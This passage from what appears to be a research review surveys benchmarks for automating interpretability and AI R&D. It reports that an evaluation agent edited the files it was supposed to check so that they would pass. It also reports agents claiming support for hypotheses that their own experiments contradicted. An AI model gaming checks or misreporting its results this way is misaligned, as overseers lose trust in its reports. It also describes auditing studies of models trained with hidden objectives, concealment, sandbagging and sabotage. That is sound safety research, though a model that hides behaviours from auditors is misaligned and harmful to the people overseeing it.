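Some of the published answers are also doubtful. Haklay and colleagues found problems beyond the Pythia head described in the first section. In the box task, the largest group is 40 attention heads that supposedly fetch the object from the right box. Haklay and colleagues ran 500 examples and measured whether each head attended to the right object, whether it promoted a wrong one, and whether replacing its output made the right answer more likely. Some of the heads' behaviour didn't match their published label.

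The most serious problem is memorisation. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit, it listed attention heads by number and described their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised this circuit. During the investigations, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and it mostly used different terms from the original paper. For other circuits, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

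To test how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results. An agent working purely from memory should do equally well no matter how noisy the results are. Claude's accuracy changed little until noise made up about 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply, so Claude was using the experiments at least in part. Its good performance with moderate noise could have come from memory or from patterns still visible through the noise.

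### How memorisation can look like progress

Suppose researchers gave the same six circuits to a new model every year. Each model would have trained on more text about these circuits than the last. If a model remembers a share m of the published answers and works out the rest correctly with probability q, its score is

score = m + (1 − m) × q

In an invented example with q fixed at 50%, raising m from 10% to 50% would lift the score from 55% to 75%. The agents would appear to have improved by 20 percentage points even though they had become no better at investigating circuits.

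Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect near the top of the scale. If a tenth of the published labels are wrong, an agent that always finds the truth scores about 90%, and later agents can score higher only by repeating the errors. Scores could therefore rise too fast in the early years and then flatten while the agents were still improving. PaperBench is less exposed to both problems because its graders rerun the submitted code, though they also use published results as the reference.

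The designed circuits in AgenticInterpBench have reliable answers, and Khan and colleagues left out two indirect-object circuits to avoid memorisation. Running HyVE on successive generations of models would be a reasonable way to measure how fast circuit analysis is being automated. However, the benchmark is public, so future models may train on its answers.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require known correct answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it passes on. After each swap, they measure how much the model's predictions change, using a standard distance between probability distributions. Averaging the two results gives a distance between every pair of heads.

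A good grouping should put heads that are close together into the same group. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all the heads. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and negative if heads are closer to another group than to their own.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-pass baseline, average |
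|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task, but the published groups were usually better. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores also agreed more with the published ones. The exception was the task on Pythia-160M, the model with the doubtful label.

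The test measures only whether the agent groups the right heads together, so an agent could group them perfectly and still describe every group wrongly. A model that had memorised a correct published grouping would also do well. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and don't claim it solves the other problems.

### Checking interpretability papers by running their code

Agents can also check interpretability research done by others. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which reads a study, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. It fills in a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

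The test covered 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate a known interpretability result. In another ten, an agent had worked on an open question, such as which circuit handles sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories by human researchers. A human expert filled in the same checklist for each project.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and 51 that they missed. Its answers agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running code, or let it read only the final report, agreement fell to about 45%. The experts needed an average of 2.2 hours to review each project. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for projects by agents and about an hour for human-written repositories, which took people more than three hours to review.

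The count of extra failures probably makes the agent look better than it is. Bai and colleagues ran it three times on each project and recorded a failure if any run found one, whereas each expert went through the checklist once. Some of the 51 also arose because the agent and the experts read the checklist differently. For example, the agent treated repeated blocks of code as redundant and the experts didn't. The three experts co-authored the study, and only one of them reviewed each project. In early tests the agent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check so that they would pass, and the developers had to restrict its access.

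Some agents drew conclusions that their own experiments contradicted. One agent, replicating the indirect-object result, wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that such conclusions come from memory of the published paper. Another agent claimed to have found an important circuit, but removing it did less damage than removing random components. A language model that only read the reports would have had trouble catching such errors.

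Checking a study is one of the few interpretability tasks for which researchers have recorded how long people take. Those times aren't enough to estimate a time horizon, because agreeing with an expert on a checklist is not the same as completing the task successfully. Bai and colleagues also tested only one agent, so their study is evidence of how capable that agent was, not of how fast agents are improving.

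### Agents that look for hidden behaviours

Circuit analysis starts with a known behaviour, whereas an alignment auditor has to find out whether a model has an unwanted one. Researchers can test auditors by training a behaviour into a model and checking whether the auditors find it. This gives researchers a more reliable answer to score against than a published circuit explanation.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes three auditing agents. The first investigates a model freely. The second builds tests for a particular behaviour, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The third looks for worrying behaviour in hundreds of conversations at once, and it found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had trained into test models.

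Of Anthropic's auditing agents, the investigator is the most like an interpretability researcher. It investigated a model with a hidden objective, with tools like those human teams had used on the same model. According to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, it found the root cause in 10–13% of its runs, and in 42% when another agent combined findings from several investigations.

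Combining runs can help even if no single investigation gets better, as with keeping the best of several neuron descriptions. If each run succeeds 13% of the time, four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time. The agent combining them would still have to recognise which finding was right.

Human teams did better on this target. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams that investigated it found the hidden objective. Four teams are a small sample, and a team's investigation isn't equivalent to one run of an agent, but the agent was probably well below the level of human specialists in mid-2025.

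A test on a single model is weak evidence about auditing in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained the behaviour into each model using either example conversations or fictional documents that describe the model behaving that way.

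Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. They report on their blog that before this training, models that had learned from conversations confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts, and models that had learned from documents confessed in response to 51%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a test model and then submitted ten guesses. A language model graded whether any of them was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when its only tool was ordinary conversation.

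### With and without interpretability tools

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator one extra tool at a time. Five of the tools used the test model's internals: sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a network into predicted words. The table gives the average effect of these five tools.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Success with conversation only | Change with interpretability tools |
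|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 40% | Up 7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | About 34% | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Not stated | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Not stated | Down 3.8 points |

Since each row covers 14 models, the average effect over all 56 is within half a point of zero. Much of the reason is one harmful tool, which steered the test model towards honesty. It lowered the success rate to 22.3% because the steered models reported problems they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads. The other four tools average roughly 38–39%, about three points better than conversation alone.

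The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. In one, a helper model writes many openings of raw text, the test model continues them outside the usual chat format, and the investigator reads the results. This tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The versions without a helper model were no better than plain conversation, partly because the investigator rarely used them. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never tried it.

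Interpretability tools did help in some cases. One hidden behaviour is scepticism about regulating AI that appears only when someone mentions specific legislation. On one test model, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, 8 with sparse autoencoder features and 14 with an activation oracle. The features suggested AI governance as a topic, so the investigator asked about it. But with two of the tools that use a helper model and not the test model's internals, the investigator found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

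In other cases, the investigator had the evidence but didn't use it well. One test model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked only generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as agents become more capable.

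AuditBench may also underrate interpretability tools. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which auditors who saw only the models' outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. In another study they cite, an agent that compared a model's activations before and after extra training inferred the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that only used prompts. The AuditBench investigator had no tool for this comparison. On the other hand, training a narrow behaviour into a model leaves clear traces in its activations, so naturally occurring problems may be harder to find with any tool.

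Success on AuditBench is therefore mostly evidence about automated questioning of models, and only partly about automated interpretability. The same is true of the exercise in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. The three models hadn't been trained to hide the sabotage, and the result doesn't show how much the agent contributed compared with the person.

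### Do the audits of 2025 and 2026 form a trend?

Single runs succeeded 10–13% of the time in Anthropic's 2025 test and 35.5% of the time on AuditBench less than a year later. These rates aren't directly comparable because the tests used different targets, investigators and scoring methods. The 2025 agent had to find the root cause of one model's behaviour. On AuditBench, one correct guess out of ten was enough, and some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every reply.

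The choice of target alone could account for the difference between the two studies. Averaged over all the tools, success on AuditBench ranged from 22% on the hardest group of models to 51% on the easiest, with the same investigator and the same 14 behaviours. That 29-point gap is larger than the gap between the studies. The choice of investigator could have had the opposite effect, since a larger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have scored higher on AuditBench.

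Sheshadri and colleagues have released their test models, investigator and scoring software, so others can repeat the audits with newer models. To measure how quickly agents are improving, researchers would need to change only the model that runs the investigator and keep the targets, tools and number of guesses the same. Running each version with and without the interpretability tools would also show whether agents are getting better at using a model's internals or only at asking it questions.

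## The same models tested on feature discovery and on general ability

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten agents on finding the SAE feature that best represents a given concept. This task depends on measuring activations, whereas an auditing agent can succeed by asking good questions without looking inside the model. Most of the ten models also have published scores on general tests, and a few have scores on tests of AI R&D. The benchmark is therefore the closest thing so far to a test of the same models on both interpretability and machine-learning research.

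### Finding one feature among 131,072

The agents study Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open language model from Google. The features come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, and each autoencoder in the test has 131,072 features. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, three of which appear at two layers of the network. The concepts include six languages, cats, gardening advice, tax filing and reports of clinical symptoms.

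An agent receives a description of the concept and a measuring tool. The agent writes up to 64 texts at a time, and the tool either lists the most active features on each text or measures features the agent names. The agent decides how many rounds to run and submits one feature within an hour. It has no internet access, so it can't look up other people's labels.

Tan and colleagues compare the submission with an "expert" feature for the same concept. For cats, the expert feature is a steering preset on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. For the other concepts, they retrieved candidate features and checked them on texts that express the concept and similar texts that don't.

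Each submission gets three scores. The rank score measures how prominent the feature is. On each of eight texts that express the concept, Tan and colleagues order all 131,072 features by how active they are. If r is a feature's average position in that order, then

rank score = 100 × 2r(expert) / (r(agent) + r(expert))

A submission as prominent as the expert feature scores 100, and a more prominent one can score up to 200.

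The selectivity score measures whether the feature is more active on those eight texts than on twelve controls. If P is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept activates the feature more than a randomly chosen control does, with ties counting as half, then

selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2P − 1)

For the steering score, Tan and colleagues steer Gemma with the feature while it follows 20 ordinary instructions, such as introducing itself in two sentences. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer expresses the concept. If T is the average rating, then

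steering = 100 × max(0, (T(feature) − max(T(unsteered), T(random))) / 4)

where "random" means steering in a random direction of the same length. The overall score is the average of the three.

### How close the agents came to the expert features

Each agent did every task three times. The table gives the averages, with the standard deviation between runs for the overall score.

| Agent's model | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
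|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 ± 1.87 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 ± 0.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 ± 2.20 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 ± 1.01 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 ± 5.42 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 ± 0.61 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
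| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 ± 0.86 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 ± 2.80 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 ± 2.62 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 ± 7.40 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The best agent, running on the Chinese model Kimi K3, reached 77% of the expert features' overall score. The top agents were within about six points of the expert features on selectivity, but the best steering score among the agents was a little over half the expert features' score.

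Tan and colleagues conclude that finding features with a causal effect is the agents' main weakness. Their test can't fully support this, because the agents had no tool for steering. They could measure when a feature was active but had to guess whether it would change Gemma's output. An interpretability researcher with the same 131,072 features would normally test a few of them by steering.

The gap in selectivity is probably smaller than it looks. Tan and colleagues checked most of the expert features on the same 20 texts they later used for scoring, which gives those features an advantage because the agents never saw the texts. The scores also can't be converted into a time horizon, because nobody timed a specialist doing the task under the agents' conditions, with the same tool and a one-hour limit.

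### Designing the right experiment and misreading the result

Claude Opus 5 investigated the cat concept well. One candidate feature had an activation of 32.92 on a sentence about a sleeping cat. The agent then tested it on phrases that contain the letters "cat" but are unrelated to the animal. The feature's activation was 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", so the agent rejected it and chose the expert feature.

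The same model failed on Portuguese. It wrote a Portuguese passage about buying bread at a bakery and translated it into Spanish and English, a sensible way to separate the language from the topic. The table shows how active the features chosen by four agents were on texts like these.

| Agent's model | Portuguese text | Spanish translation | Text in English or French | Overall score for Portuguese |
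|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 26.33 | 1.80 | 0.00 | 95.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.81 | 1.19 | 4.50 | 13.9 |

Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature even though it was more active on the English translation than on the Portuguese original. In the final test, the feature was inactive on two of the eight Portuguese sentences, and Gemma kept answering in English when Tan and colleagues used the feature to steer it.

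GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when looking for a clinical symptoms feature. Its candidate had an activation of 70.25 on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, but GLM-5.2 called this negligible in its report. When Tan and colleagues steered with the feature and asked Gemma to introduce itself, Gemma claimed to be a 32-year-old man with hypertension and type 2 diabetes. Tan and colleagues write that agents often misread their measurements, but they give individual examples rather than a count.

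Some low scores reflect the scoring method more than the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature separated the test texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert feature (88.75 against 85.00). It lost points because its average rank was about 643, compared with 13 for the expert feature, which gives a rank score of 100 × 26 / 656, or about 4.

The expert feature seems to respond to Portuguese-speaking countries and culture as well as to the language. GPT-5.6 Sol measured its activation at 33.67 on an English description of the Portuguese language, and Claude Opus 4.8 measured 45.58 on a French passage about Brazil. An agent that wanted a feature for the language alone could reasonably have picked another one. An agent can therefore lose points on this benchmark for a defensible answer, as it can on tests that use published circuit explanations as the answer key.

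The rank score is also very sensitive to a single missed text. If a feature is inactive on a text, it is ranked last, at position 131,072. Missing one text in eight therefore raises its average position to at least 16,384. On the Portuguese task, that would cut the rank score below 0.2 even if the feature ranked first on the other seven texts.

The features that agents chose sometimes beat the expert feature. For real-estate listings, two of them got steering scores of about 90 and 94, whereas the expert feature got 39. But the stronger steering also damaged Gemma's writing, which the steering score doesn't penalise. About a third of the answers were broken or severely repetitive with one feature, and just over half with the other.

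### A correlation based on four models

Tan and colleagues compare the models' overall scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning and office work into one number. They report a rank correlation of 0.80 and conclude that interpretability skill broadly follows general ability. The comparison covers only the four of the ten models that have index scores at a similar reasoning setting.

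| Model | Intelligence Index (version 4.2) | SAEScientist-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 57.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 59.57 |

The two rankings are the same except that the bottom two models swap places. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8

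Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings would match the index at least this well, so a random ranking would do so one time in six.

A rough confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. The usual method transforms the correlation of 0.8 to ½ ln((1 + 0.8) / (1 − 0.8)), or 1.10, which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). With four models, the standard error is 1 and the 95% interval for the correlation is −0.70 to 1.00. With all ten models, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.34 to 0.95.

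Scores published when the models came out allow a slightly larger comparison, of seven models. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gives 61 for Claude Opus 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 57 for Kimi K3 and 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 54.8. Claude Sonnet 5 has 53 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Luna has 51 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). The rank correlation between index score and feature discovery is about 0.57, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.93. The two rankings differ most for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is second on the index but fifth at finding features, and Claude Sonnet 5, which is sixth on the index but third at finding features.

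This calculation has its own weakness, because the index scores are mostly for each model's maximum reasoning effort, while the agents in SAEScientist-Bench ran at a "high" setting. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, which uses a later version of the index, Claude Opus 5's score rises from 39 at low effort to 51 at maximum, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 33 to 47. Effort can also change which model scores higher. In Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, Grok 4.6 scores 44 at high effort, which is below GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort but above its 42 at high effort.

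A positive correlation is still plausible, since finding features takes planning and careful reading of results, which also help on many general tests. But it would show only that models with higher general ability tend to be better at finding features, not that the two abilities improve at the same rate. The scores come from a single round of tests, and a rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between them.

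### What changed between successive models

The ten agents include two pairs of successive models, each pair from one developer: Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares their gains on SAEScientist-Bench with their gains on other tests. The last three rows are OpenAI's own measurements and cover only its models.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol |
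|---|---|---|
| SAEScientist-Bench, overall | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Rank | +5.1 | −4.0 |
| Selectivity | +1.0 | +5.8 |
| Steering | +2.4 | +7.0 |
| Intelligence Index | +5 | +4 |
| OpenAI's index of self-improvement tests | – | +16.2 |
| Debugging OpenAI's research systems | – | +18.3 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | – | +11.5 |

Both overall gains on SAEScientist-Bench are about three points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. With three runs per model, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points for the Claude pair and 1.7 for the GPT pair, so neither gain reaches two standard errors. The average gain across the two pairs is 2.9 points with a standard error of 1.8, which is also below two standard errors.

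Selectivity, one of the smaller scores, did change by more than the runs usually vary. GPT-5.6 Sol's selectivity was 5.8 points higher than GPT-5.5's, with a standard error of 0.6, which closed about 40% of the gap to the expert features. But GPT-5.5 ran in one harness, Cursor (a commercial coding tool), and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in another, OpenAI's Codex. On PostTrainBench, a different harness changed one model's score by 12 points, so the improvement in selectivity could come from the model, the harness or both.

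Both Claude models ran in Cursor, so they make the fairer comparison. But Claude Opus 4.8's overall score varied so much between runs that a three-point gain could easily be noise.

GPT-5.6 Sol improved far more on OpenAI's tests than on SAEScientist-Bench. OpenAI's tests include fixing research code, speeding up programs for graphics chips and improving another model by training it. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. No other pair of models here was tested on both interpretability and AI R&D. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that the work of improving AI systems is being automated faster than the search for features.

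The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Points on different tests aren't equivalent; the Intelligence Index, for example, rose only 4 points over the same step. OpenAI designed its own index and most of the tests in it, and it has a commercial interest in showing a large improvement. The 95% interval for the GPT pair's gain on SAEScientist-Bench is roughly −0.4 to 6.3 points, so the true improvement might be zero or twice the measured one.

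GPT-5.6 Luna is a cheaper model from the same release as Sol. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 57.9% on its self-improvement index and Luna 41.9%, a difference of 16 points. On SAEScientist-Bench, where both models ran in the same harness, Codex, Sol was 7 points ahead. This suggests that whatever makes Sol better at AI R&D also helps it find features, though the standard error is 4.3 points. Because the two models came out on the same day, comparing them doesn't show how fast models are improving at either task.

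The models in each pair were also released too close together for a large gain to be likely. Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 57 days later. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's recent data suggests, they grow by about half a doubling in 57 days. Given how steeply success rates fall with task length on METR's tasks, on average, that would raise a model's success rate from 50% to 57%, or from 80% to 84%. A gain of a few points on SAEScientist-Bench is therefore compatible both with progress as fast as on METR's tasks and with no progress.

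Comparing models released further apart would solve most of this problem. If Tan and colleagues or others ran models released a year apart in one harness, a large improvement would be visible even with the present noise. Detecting a three-point gain between neighbouring models would take about ten runs per model instead of three.

### Comparing the two fields by date

Points on different scales are hard to compare, so the table uses dates instead. It lists when AI systems first reached several milestones in each field, based on results from the earlier sections. Each date is when researchers reported or measured the result, so AI systems may have had the ability earlier.

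| Milestone | Machine-learning research | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| First useful result at large scale | Empty | May 2023: GPT-4 describes every neuron in GPT-2 XL |
| Matching or beating experts on a narrow measure | 2024: agents outscore experts on RE-Bench with a two-hour budget | 2024: MAIA describes image neurons about as well as experts |
| Paper scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold | 2025: one paper by AI Scientist-v2 | Empty |
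| Saturating a benchmark | 2025 or early 2026: CORE-Bench | Empty |
| 50% success on tasks that take a skilled person a working day | February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 | Empty |
| Beating researchers on a scored problem after they had a week | April 2026: Anthropic's agents study weak supervision | Empty |
| Acceptable paper on an unpublished research question | Empty | Empty |

The cell for a first useful result in machine learning is empty because no obvious event marks one. Programmers gradually adopted language models for small pieces of code, and METR's measurements go back to models that could do only a few seconds of work. The empty cell does not mean that interpretability was automated first.

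The bottom row is empty in both columns because reviewers rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations. The papers addressed questions about the insides of models, so the failures count against the automation of interpretability research at least as much as against the automation of machine-learning research in general.

Four cells are empty only on the interpretability side, mostly because nobody has run the test. No one has timed specialists on a set of interpretability tasks, so there is no time horizon to compare with a working day. No one appears to have given agents a week-long interpretability problem with a numerical score and a human team to beat. SAEScientist-Bench doesn't fill any of these cells, because its agents came close to the expert features on selectivity but didn't match them, and the benchmark is far from saturated.

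Matching experts on a narrow measure is the only milestone with a date in both columns. Both dates are in 2024, so the lag is less than a year, and either field could have been first. The comparison is loose because MAIA had to describe single neurons, while the RE-Bench agents had to improve working software. One shared milestone also can't show whether a lag is growing or shrinking.

The missing saturation date is especially easy to misread as slow progress because the interpretability benchmarks are newer. CORE-Bench dates from 2024 and took about fifteen months to saturate. Khan and colleagues published their circuit benchmark in June 2026, and SAEScientist-Bench followed in September. At CORE-Bench's pace, SAEScientist-Bench would saturate at the end of 2027.

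## Records of AI use in laboratories and interpretability teams

AI companies and interpretability teams keep records of how they use agents in their own work. These records show how much of the ability measured by benchmarks is used in practice, but they are hard for outsiders to check. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence about the automation of AI R&D depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic.

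### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI R&D its Claude models perform. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. The descriptions in the table come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

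| Level | How the work gets done | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, decides what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without people | 0% |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3 | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | AI has a smaller role, or none at AL0 | Under 10% |

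The last two shares follow from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above. In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and had a language model rate the work. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the project, lists two things outsiders would need to verify the result: a method shared by several companies, and a check of the rating model by a third party or another company's model. If the rater always gave Claude slightly too much credit, the index would be too high, but its trend would still be informative. Changing the rater partway through could distort the trend too.

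Work records may also miss some of what people contribute. An agent leaves a long log of everything it does, but a researcher who spends half an hour deciding which experiment to run may leave only one line in Slack.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a separate index for interpretability or any other research area, but it does have some data by team. METR examined the company's internal data in the autumn of 2026, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data it could see. The list includes staff surveys of AI's usefulness, broken down by team, and counts of code for some research teams. Anthropic could probably calculate the index for its interpretability researchers alone.

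### What a rise from 1% to 26% means

Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such an extrapolation depends heavily on the assumed curve. The share would reach 51% in February 2027 if it kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, but 92% if its log-odds kept rising steadily from a share of 1% in February 2026. The February 2026 share was reported only as "less than 1%", and starting from 0.1% instead would raise the log-odds result to 99%.

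The share can also rise without Claude taking over anything that people used to lead. According to Anthropic, its staff use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. If Claude leads one of a company's 100 tasks, and the company adds 34 new tasks that Claude also leads, Claude's share rises from 1% to 26%, although people still lead the other 99.

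The index is therefore better evidence of how automated the work is than of how fast that is changing. In August 2026, Claude took part in nearly all of Anthropic's AI R&D, but people still closely directed most of it.

### Code and staff surveys

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without accounting for quality.

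The share of code is also becoming less useful as a measure of progress, because it can rise by at most another quarter. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic presumably benefit from Claude's coding too, but the share doesn't show whether Claude can explain what their experiments found.

Staff surveys give large but unreliable numbers. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised a different staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

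The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, Anthropic staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort.

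### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR also used benchmark scores to estimate the speed-up. Over about eleven weeks, it studied data on Anthropic's training methods, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. According to Infobae, METR estimated that the use of AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but this estimate was very uncertain.

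A company can progress only twice as fast even if its staff are right that AI makes them 12 times as productive at some of their work. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster, the work as a whole gets done about twice as fast. Even if AI speeds up 90% of the work that much, the overall speed-up is only 5.7 times, because the remaining work then takes most of the time. At Anthropic, for example, human code review became a bottleneck once engineers began to produce more code.

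METR's estimate is better evidence than the surveys because it doesn't depend on how productive people feel. But the benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to verify, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He argued that explaining the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, and promised a separate analysis by the company.

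Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for interpretability, because the estimate would need a score that tracks the field's progress over several years. Scores for neuron descriptions can't be used for this, since researchers kept changing what the scores measured.

### Tests that Anthropic repeats with new models

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The code must still pass a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

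The speed-up in Anthropic's records doubled about every 2.7 months. This is the clearest evidence of a rate in those records, because only the model changes between measurements. It isn't comparable with METR's doubling time of about four months, which is for the length of tasks. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

A second test comes closer to measuring the judgment that interpretability research requires. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each of these moments, the researcher had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour. Various Claude models received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was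 better than the researcher's choice.

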